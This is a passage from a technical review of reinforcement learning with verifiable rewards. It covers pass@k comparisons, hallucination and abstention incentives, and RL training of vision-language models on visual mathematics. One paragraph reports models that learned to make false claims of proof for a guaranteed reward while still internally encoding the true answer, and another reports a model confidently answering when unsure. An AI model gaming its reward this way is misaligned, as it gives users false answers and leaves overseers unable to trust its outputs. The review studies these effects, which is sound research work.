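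A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works. A convincing study needs a second model family, problems published after the model's release, and a control run with random rewards, which *Spurious Rewards* recommends. It also needs an accurate score for the base model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, report base-model scores that differ from official or standardized ones. If the starting score is too low, part of the apparent gain may only be the model learning to follow the test's format. The same caution applies to work on images, much of which starts from Qwen2.5-VL.

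### Evidence of gains beyond the base model

The largest claimed expansion comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model learned to imitate them before training with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base model across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. Of 538 test problems that the base models had never solved, 226 became solvable.

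The design does not show that reinforcement learning produced this expansion. The teacher's solutions bring in outside information, as distillation does, and no control run separates their effect from GRPO's. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model built for long reasoning scored 0% at pass@1 on AIME 2024, which suggests that many of its answers ran out of tokens or that the checker could not read them. The study better supports the practical lesson that a few dozen worked examples may give RLVR some correct attempts to reinforce on problems where it would otherwise have none.

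In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH without a teacher model. Some problems the model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by 4.6. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, but here each wrong answer earned −1, so training could make those answers less likely and shift probability to alternatives, some of them correct. This is the best evidence here that pass@k can fall even while a model makes real gains, although it comes from one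 model, and 256 failures do not prove that the model could not solve a problem.

Such gains may depend on how the model was trained beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, only pass@1 rose. But 32 attempts is a low limit, and in many of Yue and colleagues' tests the base model overtook the trained one only with more attempts than that.

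Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning to use a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. A model given supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the questions, so the contrast with that model is stronger. Zhai and colleagues still attribute the gain from reinforcement learning to better use of strategies that the base model already had.

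### Proofs of open problems

All of these pass@k comparisons used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest systems of late 2026 can do far more. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Credit for the method is in dispute. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson wrote that month, in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!", that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

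These results show how far AI reasoning has advanced, but not how much of the advance is due to RLVR. The companies have not published how they trained the models, and larger-scale pretraining, better search and thousands of parallel agents may all have contributed. A proof checker also makes pass@k a practical measure, because it can pick out a single correct proof from thousands of attempts.

Improved reliability alone can also look like a new ability. If an argument needs 100 correct steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the model completes the argument about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. In a test with 256 attempts, the problem would almost certainly appear newly solved, although the model could already perform every step.

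The steps still have to appear in the model's attempts. Shan Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and the reward raised its success rate on a problem only after it had sampled a correct solution. Penalizing wrong answers can make rare alternatives more likely, but training cannot reward an ability that never appears in the samples. A model may be able to derive a missing mathematical step from others it knows, but it cannot derive a name it never stored or a number in a diagram that its visual tokens do not encode.

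## Factual knowledge and hallucination in text

A reward based only on the final answer does not directly affect most of the facts a model states, and it scores "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. But when the answer itself is a fact, the reward directly favors recalling it. Two studies of these effects seem to contradict each other. One found that reasoning models hallucinate more, meaning they make more false or unsupported statements. The other found that reinforcement learning makes models much better at recalling facts.

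### Error rates of reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six reasoning models with six non-reasoning counterparts. It paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. DeepSeek had produced the other four reasoning models by distillation, fine-tuning three Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B on responses from R1.

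All twelve models took three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception, and HalluQA has 450 similar questions in Chinese. In both, another language model judges whether the answer is truthful. HaluEval-QA gives a question with one correct and one false answer, and the model has to pick the correct one. The reasoning models made more errors on all three. These are the error rates for three of the pairs:

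| Model | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.0% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.8% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.1% | 96.9% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 87.8% | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.2% | 95.4% | 85.4% |

The highest rates probably include failures other than hallucination. Random guessing on HaluEval-QA gives an error rate of 50%, so ignorance alone cannot explain a rate of 88.4%. Many responses may have contained no readable choice, for example because they ran out of tokens. The distilled models were also trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and the 7-billion-parameter one started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialized mathematics model, rather than from the general model it is paired with.

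R1 and V3 make a better comparison, since R1's training started from V3's pretrained model. R1's error rate was about 8 points higher than V3's on two tests and 19 points higher on the third. But the error rate of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was 3 to 8 points lower than GPT-4o's on all three tests. Li and Ng list o1 and GPT-4o in their results but do not count them among the six pairs.

In a sample of 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, most of R1's errors came from a wrong intermediate step. Less often, R1 reasoned correctly and then gave a different answer, or reached the right answer and kept reasoning until it reached a wrong one. Because the sample contains only questions that R1 got wrong, it can't show how often R1's longer reasoning corrected a mistake that V3 made.

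### Why answer rewards might encourage false statements

Li and Ng propose three causes, all stemming from a reward that depends only on the final answer. The first is noise. If a model answers correctly with a small probability p, most responses produce no update and a few produce a large one. The standard deviation of the update size is √((1 − p)/p) times its mean, or about 10 times at p = 0.01. This makes training unstable, but it doesn't by itself favor false statements over true ones.

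They also argue that a model has to keep its responses varied to find the rare correct answers, and that more varied responses contain more falsehoods. This seems to conflict with what usually happens in RLVR. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, but they also describe how basic reinforcement learning tends to make responses less varied. DAPO raised its upper clipping limit to counter this.

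The third cause is that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer, because a group with no correct responses provides no learning signal. This explains why some factual errors persist through training, but not why training would increase them.

A simpler explanation is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a model is asked in which country a film's director was born. It names the wrong director, but that person was also born in France, so the answer "France" earns the full reward and training reinforces the wrong name too. As with the misread triangle, training puts little pressure on the model to get intermediate facts right when several false ones lead to the same answer.

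### Rewarding true statements along the way

Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), uses a separate model to check each sentence of the chain of thought against Wikipedia passages that come with each factual training question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check". The response's reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the answer is correct. If the response about the film has a correct answer and four sentences, two supported, one neutral and one contradicted, its reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25.

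FSPO then adjusts the advantage of individual sentences in the response. If the whole response has an advantage of +0.9, the false sentence gets −0.9 and the rest keep +0.9. In a response with a negative advantage, the supported sentences get a positive one. The model can also learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, because the responses usually differ in their sentence scores.

The researchers trained the models on 2,000 factual questions that require combining several facts and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The Qwen2.5-7B base model's error rate fell from 61.8% to 41.6% on TruthfulQA, from 60.5% to 48.0% on HalluQA, and from 52.0% to 17.0% on HaluEval-QA. Its accuracy on the MATH subset rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved on every test of hallucination and mathematics.

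Ordinary GRPO on the same data would have produced some of this improvement, but FSPO did better than ordinary GRPO on both the MATH subset and HaluEval-QA. It also did better than a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but gave every token the same advantage, which suggests that assigning credit sentence by sentence helps. The HaluEval-QA result is probably inflated, because that test takes its questions from HotpotQA, which also supplied training questions. Using 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 brought no further gain on HaluEval-QA.

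In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues split the chain of thought into atomic facts, which are single claims such as a person's place of birth, and check each one against reference knowledge. The share that passes contributes to the reward. This can be more precise than checking whole sentences, because a sentence can combine a true claim with a false one. Models trained this way hallucinated less on three benchmarks and kept their reasoning ability on two others.

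A model can also avoid false statements by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* addresses this problem for long answers, again with online reinforcement learning and automatic fact-checking. Averaged over six benchmarks, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points while the answers became 23% more detailed.

All of these methods need something to check statements against, which is much harder to supply than a list of final answers. They also score only what the model writes. A penalty for naming the wrong director makes that name less likely but does not supply the right one.

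### Better recall of stored facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether answer rewards can improve recall itself. They trained three models with GRPO to answer factual questions directly, without a chain of thought. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training, so a model could not do better by memorizing the training answers.

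| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain over all twelve results is about 27%. Excluding SimpleQA, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on average. Larger models can benefit too, as Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Supervised fine-tuning helped much less on that test, and taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped only marginally.

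Part of the gain could come from learning what kind of answer a test expects. On PopQA, whose questions follow fixed templates, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 22.1%, almost as high as reinforcement learning did. But training on one dataset also improved accuracy on the others, apart from SimpleQA, so familiarity with a format probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A lenient judge is also an unlikely explanation, because in a check of 200 answers the judge never accepted one that human annotators rejected.

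To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the untrained models. They then looked at questions that a model had got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The trained model got about 52% of these questions right if the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% if it had appeared in at least 65. Even when the correct answer had never appeared, the trained models got 6 to 13% of the questions right.

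These recoveries do not mean that training added facts. As with unsolved mathematics problems, the model may be able to produce an answer that is absent from its samples, and some recoveries may be better guesses. After training, the model did about as well on pass@k with one or two attempts as it had with 16 or 32 before training, and the gap was substantially smaller at 256 attempts. This pattern is expected if training raises the probability of correct answers the model could already produce.

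The most useful training questions were ones that the model seemed unable to answer. Questions it never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. An equally large set that the model already answered correctly at least half the time produced only 31%. The hard questions worked because repeated sampling during training turned up some correct answers to reinforce. If the model happened to guess the answer to a training question, this process could even teach it a fact it had never stored, but that cannot explain the gains on test questions about other facts.

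This works only if the fact sometimes appears in the model's samples. On SimpleQA, the models started at around 4 to 5% accuracy, rewards were extremely rare, and no training method brought a meaningful improvement. A strict checker can also make rewards too rare. When only exact matches with the stored answer were rewarded, the gains on Natural Questions fell from 13–16 points to 1–4 points, because many correct answers with different wording received no reward.

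### Why guessing pays

Better recall still leaves questions that the model cannot answer, and for those the best response is to say so. Suppose a model answers "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" eight times. Two responses correctly name the Boardwalk club, four name other venues, and two are "I don't know". If wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, they get the same negative advantage. If wrong answers cost a point, abstaining comes out ahead of the average:

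| Response | Number | Advantage if an error earns 0 | Advantage if an error earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Boardwalk | 2 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Another venue | 4 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.58 | +0.30 |

With the usual reward, the advantages of the six attempts to answer add up to +1.15, and those of the two abstentions add up to −1.15. Training therefore pushes the model towards answering, although two thirds of its answers are wrong. With the penalty, the sums are −0.60 for answering and +0.60 for abstaining, so training pushes the model towards abstaining.

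If a correct answer earns 1, an error −λ and an abstention 0, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty for errors, this threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being correct is worth making. The threshold rises to 50% when λ = 1 and 75% when λ = 3.

The bias towards answering may carry over to tasks outside training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning on only GSM8K mathematics problems made a model more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool was available. But prompting the model to reason step by step had a similar effect without any training, so the reward cannot be the only cause.

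### When penalties for errors backfire

A model that calculated its expected reward would follow the threshold exactly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradual training may not produce this behavior. If the average question falls below the threshold, training can make the model less likely to answer any question, including those it would get right. Once it abstains almost every time, a group rarely contains an answer to reinforce, and the drift penalty has almost no effect. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty for wrong answers took no more than ten updates to stop the model from answering questions it could still solve.

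GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can remove the effect of the penalty's size. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and seven are abstentions, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should set the confidence threshold for answering at 82%, but in such groups the threshold is 50%, the same as for a penalty of 1.

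Che and colleagues avoid both problems by having the model answer every question and report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. The model receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)² for its confidence report, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is highest on average when c equals the probability that the answer is correct. When the model is in use, software withholds its low-confidence answers. In their experiments, the method increased accuracy, the share of questions answered, and the match between confidence and accuracy.

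Rewarding abstention directly requires a similar balance. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems and gave it a smaller reward for "I don't know". When the model answered, it was right about 70% of the time, so answering brought a higher average reward as long as the reward for "I don't know" was less than about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. No run that started below this threshold ended with the model abstaining on nearly every problem.

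The same study shows that a model can give false answers while retaining the information behind the true ones. In a set of logic puzzles, models received a guaranteed reward for claiming, without proof, that a conclusion followed from the premises. When this earned more than attempting an honest answer, models learned to make the claim even when it was false. In one of these settings, a linear probe trained before reinforcement learning could still read the true answer from the model's internal vectors afterward.

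*REIN* (2026) rewards "I don't know" only when a question seems beyond the model's knowledge, which it estimates from a group of sampled answers. If any sample is correct, it penalizes abstaining. This makes sense for facts the model never stored, but it can also reward abstaining on facts the model knows but rarely recalls. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, eight samples will contain no correct answer 66% of the time. Rewarding abstention in those groups could suppress the facts that Yang and colleagues found most useful to train on.

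### How recall and hallucination can both increase

The findings are compatible if missing facts, poor recall and failure to abstain are treated as separate problems. Rewarding correct answers can make a stored fact easier to recall, provided the model already produces it sometimes. It does little to teach the model a fact it never stored, except to reinforce lucky guesses. In both cases, it also discourages the model from abstaining.

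Suppose a model answers 21 of 100 questions correctly and 39 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 40. After training, it answers 34 correctly and 60 incorrectly, and declines 6. Its accuracy rises by 13 points, but that score doesn't reflect the 21 additional wrong answers because it counts wrong answers and abstentions the same way. A hallucination rate includes the additional wrong answers but doesn't show that the model recalls more facts.

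Hu and colleagues' survey describes another disagreement, over the order of training. One study it cites found that supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR can reduce hallucination, while either method alone tends to increase it. Li and Ng found more hallucination even in models trained with both. Four of their six reasoning models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the results for those four are consistent with both findings, and the conflict comes mainly from R1 and QwQ-32B. The survey also cites two studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on questions with no answer.

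None of this evidence isolates the effect of the reward, because released models differ in too many other ways. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a review from October 2026, still lists the idea that rewards favor answering over abstaining as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that randomly assign different rewards and measure false answers, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions.

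The newest commercial models show the same trade-off. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic's evaluators also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Claude Fable 5.

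By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in 2026, often responded "Unsure" on a multilingual test of factual knowledge. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card, the model gave that response to 55.2% of the questions and answered only 12.1% incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared.

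## Extending the training to images, and the errors that remain

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and by April several groups had applied its method to vision-language models. Three of their projects, Vision-R1, MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker, were often used for comparison in later work. All three reward correct final answers, in two cases together with the required format, but none rewards an accurate reading of the image. Their models gained several points on visual mathematics. Researchers who examined the errors that models still made after such training traced most of them to perception.

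### Three early projects

Each project trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Model | Supervised start | Problems used for RLVR | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-R1-7B | 200,000 chains of thought | about 10,000 | 68.1% → 73.5% | 46.7% → 52.4% |
| MM-Eureka-7B | none | 15,616 | 68.2% → 73.0% | 47.9% → 50.3% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | none | about 16,000 | 68.2% → 74.9% | 46.3% → 54.2% |

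MathVista consists of mathematical questions about charts, figures and everyday pictures. MathVerse contains geometry and function problems in several versions, which differ in how much of the information is in the diagram rather than the text.

In *Vision-R1*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) first tried reinforcement learning alone, which produced fairly short responses and small gains. They then added a supervised stage before it, using reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Because R1 cannot take images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote a rough solution to each problem and used it to write a detailed description of the image. R1 solved the problem from that description. The researchers kept the chains of thought that reached the correct answer and paired them with the original images to train their model.

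The method's accuracy depends on what the image description includes. One question required a figure from a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati. When the description left out the values, R1 suggested 34.2, apparently from memory. When the description listed them, R1 gave the correct figure, 40.1.

The initial supervised training alone lowered the model's average accuracy on MathVista, MathVerse and MM-Math (a set of school problems) from 49.6% to 44.5% and made its responses very long. GRPO then raised the average to 55.4%, but only when each response was limited to about 4,000 tokens for the first 100 steps and 8,000 for the next 100. With a limit of 16,000 from the beginning, the average reached 47.7%.

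Reinforcement learning without the supervised start reached 50.7%. Most of the gap between it and the full method comes from MM-Math, where the full method scored 40.2% and reinforcement learning alone 28.8%. On MathVerse the two were level, at 52.4% and 52.6%, so the case for the examples from R1 seems to depend mainly on one benchmark. For these comparisons, Huang and colleagues tested the model at every fifth step of the last 50 training steps and reported the best checkpoint, which inflates all the trained scores a little.

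Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) skipped the supervised start in *MM-Eureka*. Their first version used InternVL2.5, another open model family. A later one used Qwen2.5-VL and school mathematics problems they had collected. They observed that trained models sometimes returned to the image. In one example, the model calculated a result that did not match a value it had read earlier, so it read the image again and corrected its answer.

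Their 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 56.5% on MathVerse but fell from 40.1% to 34.4% on MathVision, a set of competition problems. On MathVista's geometry problems, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 56.7% after the first stage of training. A second stage on about 2,000 geometry problems brought it back up to 70.2%.

In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) also trained without a teacher model, but they changed GRPO in two ways. When they trained the 72-billion-parameter model, the share of training examples with a nonzero advantage fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 steps. They therefore stored responses with nonzero advantages and reused them, favoring those with the largest advantages. They also found that reinforcement learning did not teach the models to check their own work, so they added a phrase such as "Wait, does it seem right?" to some finished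 responses and had the model continue. When the continuation ended in a correct answer, they also trained the model to imitate it. The 72-billion-parameter model's score on MathVista rose from 74.8% to 80.4%.

None of the three projects puts much emphasis on whether to freeze or train the vision encoder. Wu and colleagues tested both options on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In each of four comparisons, average accuracy on six benchmarks differed by less than a percentage point.

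### How much the methods explain

The three projects used very different methods and data, yet their 7-billion-parameter models gained similar amounts on MathVista, between 4.8 and 6.7 points. Xiao and colleagues did about as well with a much simpler run, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with plain GRPO on problems from Geometry3K, whose training set has only 2,101. The model rose from 68.1% to 73.3% on MathVista and from 47.4% to 51.3% on MathVerse. MathVista's test set has 1,000 questions, so a score of 73% has a margin of error of almost three points either way, which is too large for the ranking of these models to mean much.

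As with text, much of the gain probably comes from abilities the model already had. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, but it also improved by 9 to 11 points in physics, chemistry and biology. A model cannot learn much biology from mathematics problems, yet supervised fine-tuning on the same problems also added about 7 points in both chemistry and biology, while accuracy in mathematics fell slightly. The model may therefore have learned something general about answering school questions. Reinforcement learning contributed more than that, since it raised accuracy in mathematics by 12.8 points.

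The 32-billion-parameter model shows a limit that also appeared in text. Meng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem before and after training. The model became more reliable on problems it had already solved at least once, but the number it never solved barely changed. They attribute this to missing knowledge that better reasoning cannot supply. The same pattern would appear if the model misread a problem's diagram every time.

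The choice of training problems makes such misreadings harder to correct. VL-Rethinker was trained only on questions that the starting model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and the first version of MM-Eureka applied a similar filter. This saves computation but removes any problem that the model never solves because it always misreads the diagram. In most of the remaining problems, the model can already read the diagram some of the time or can reach the answer without reading it correctly.

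Some reported gains also depend on the starting score used. Xiao and colleagues list the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 63.1% on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, in one comparison and at 60.2% in another. The model scored 63.1% after training with plain GRPO, so the gain was either zero or 2.9 points. Vision-R1's training included problems from MathVision and We-Math, another mathematics benchmark, so neither is a fair test of that model.

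### Counting the remaining errors

Four groups classified the wrong answers that models gave after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Wrong answers examined | Who labelled them | Share with a perception error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after GRPO | 200 from four benchmarks | the researchers | 67% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B after GRPO | 50 from MathVista, 25 from MathVerse | three annotators | 72% and 68% |
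| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after GRPO | 50 from MathVista, 25 from MathVerse | three annotators | 78% and 76% |
| Vision-R1 | errors on four benchmarks | GPT-5 | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | errors on three benchmarks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% |

The first row comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues, who trained their model on the questions collected for VL-Rethinker. They sorted the other errors into faulty inferences, miscalculations, and final answers that contradicted the reasoning before them.

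The next two rows come from Xiao and colleagues, whose annotators looked for a false description of the image that mattered for solving the problem. The samples are so small that the differences among these four figures could easily be due to chance. With 25 answers, a result of 76% is compatible with a true share from about 57% to 89%.

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to sort Vision-R1's errors into three types. GPT-5 attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic, including arithmetic, which leaves about 12% for missing or false knowledge.

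The highest figure comes from Wu and colleagues, who counted Qwen3-VL-8B's errors before applying their own training. Alibaba had already used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen3-VL family, so this figure is still for a model after reinforcement learning.

### Answers with more than one error

Part of the spread comes from how the researchers counted errors. Two groups, Tian et al. and Wang, Guo et al., divided errors among categories and found perception shares of 55% and 67%. The other two groups checked whether a response contained any perception error, and their shares range from 68% to 87%. A response with both a misreading and a faulty inference always counts towards perception in that check, but may be put in another category when the labeller has to choose one.

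A model might assign the 10 in the triangle problem to BC, correctly decide to compute √(6² + 10²), and then get 12.7 instead of 11.7. Its perimeter of 28.7 would be wrong because of both the misreading and the arithmetic. A yes-or-no check would count this as a perception error, but correcting either mistake alone would not produce 24. So even if most wrong answers contain a perception error, fixing those errors would not necessarily correct most of the answers.

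*Lost in Perception* comes closer to measuring how many errors better perception would prevent. Replacing the diagrams with written descriptions removed about half of the errors on school geometry problems, but almost none on Olympiad problems.

Xiao and colleagues took their problems from MathVista's geometry questions and from the versions of MathVerse that put most or all of the information in the diagram. This is sensible for finding weaknesses in perception, but it tends to produce a higher share of perception errors than an ordinary mix of questions would.

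Labels made by models add further uncertainty. The prompt that Wu and colleagues published for Claude Haiku 4.5 contains the question, the response and the correct answer, but no image. If Claude had no other access to the image, it could only infer a misreading from the text. A response with tidy algebra and a wrong result looks like a perception error even when the real fault is a misapplied theorem.

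They compared 40 of Claude's judgments with human ones and found that 33 matched, an error rate of 17.5%. If Claude erred equally often in both directions, it would have flagged at most 82.5% of wrong answers, even if every one of them involved a misreading. It flagged 86.9%, so at that error rate it must have reported too many perception errors. If all its mistakes were of this kind, the true share would be about 69%, close to the 67% that Wang, Guo and colleagues found by hand. This estimate is rough because 40 judgments is a small sample and the error rate among wrong answers may differ from the overall rate.

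Even with these corrections, perception errors remain the largest category in every count that sorts errors by type. There is good evidence that misreadings are common among the errors these models still make in visual mathematics.

### Why a large share does not show a lack of progress

These shares cannot show whether training improved perception. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers before training, 60 because of perception and 40 because of reasoning. Training then fixes 15 of the perception errors and 25 of the reasoning errors. Perception now causes 45 of the remaining 60 errors, so its share has risen from 60% to 75% even though the model misreads fewer images.

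To measure change, researchers have to examine the same problems before and after training. Xiao and colleagues did this with 50 MathVista problems and two models that they trained with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and the required format. They recorded whether each response read the image correctly and whether its answer was correct:

| Reading of the image and answer | Qwen2-VL-7B before | Qwen2-VL-7B after | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after |
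|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading, correct answer | 15 | 23 | 19 | 23 |
| Correct reading, wrong answer | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Misreading, correct answer | 4 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Misreading, wrong answer | 27 | 22 | 17 | 11 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 20 wrong answers before training and 12 afterwards. The number of wrong answers with a misreading fell from 17 to 11, but the share with one rose from 85% to 92%.

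That drop still overstates the progress in perception, because correct answers can also contain misreadings. When those are included, the total fell only from 28 to 26. After training, the model gave eight more correct answers, but the number containing a misreading also rose, by four. Of its 38 correct answers, 15 now included a false statement about the image that the annotators considered important. Rewards based only on the final answer gave responses like these full credit.

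After training, Qwen2-VL-7B gave nine more correct answers, and the number of correct answers with a correct reading rose by eight. Its misreadings fell from 31 to 27. One could argue from the same table that training mostly helped Qwen2-VL-7B solve problems it read correctly, and mostly helped the other model work around misreadings.

### McNemar's test on 50 problems

Xiao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the changes in perception could be due to chance. The test compares each model's results on the same problems before and after training. It uses only the problems that the model read correctly one time and misread the other, because the rest provide no evidence of a change in either direction.

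For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six problems changed. The model read four correctly only after training and two correctly only before it. If training had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

p = 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) / 2⁶ = 44/64 ≈ 0.69

There are 1, 6 and 15 ways to get zero, one and two heads, respectively, in six coin flips, and the factor of 2 covers splits in the other direction. Qwen2-VL-7B improved on five problems and got worse on one, so p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 64 ≈ 0.22. Neither p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

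The test is too weak to support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary RLVR fails to improve perception effectively. With six changed problems, the result would have been significant only if all six had changed in the same direction (p ≈ 0.03). A standard approximation puts the change in the rate of correct readings between a loss of about 6 percentage points and a gain of about 14 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and between a loss of 1 point and a gain of 17 for Qwen2-VL-7B. An improvement as large as many of the benchmark gains would fall well within either range.

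Suppose training really corrected the model's reading of 14% of problems and spoiled it on another 4%, a net gain of 10 points. A study of 50 problems would find a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. A study would need roughly 150 problems to find one four times out of five.

Both models also scored higher overall. Together they have nine improvements and three losses, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. This p-value is only a rough guide because the same 50 problems are counted twice. The data fit a modest improvement in perception at least as well as they fit no improvement.

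The same paper reports a statistically significant improvement for Perception-R1, a model trained with an added reward for describing the image accurately. Compared with the untrained model, it did better on 10 of the 50 problems and worse on 2 (p ≈ 0.04), which is reasonable evidence that it reads images better. Perception-R1 read 30 of the 50 correctly and the GRPO model read 24, but the test against the untrained model does not establish that the added reward works better than plain GRPO. That would require comparing the two trained models with each other on the same problems.

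### Other evidence of change

Larger benchmarks can reveal smaller changes. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on reasoning problems in text and images, without any data aimed at perception:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, vision-intensive problems | 26.4% | 36.6% |
| We-Math | 30.9% | 36.9% |
| RealWorldQA | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| A-OKVQA | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| MMStar | 64.4% | 62.8% |
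| POPE | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The first two benchmarks test visual mathematics, and the model improved substantially on both. The other four depend more on perception. POPE, for example, tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image. Accuracy rose on one of these four, fell on two and barely changed on the other. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11 points on the MathVerse problems, while its scores on the perception benchmarks changed by between −1 and +3 points.

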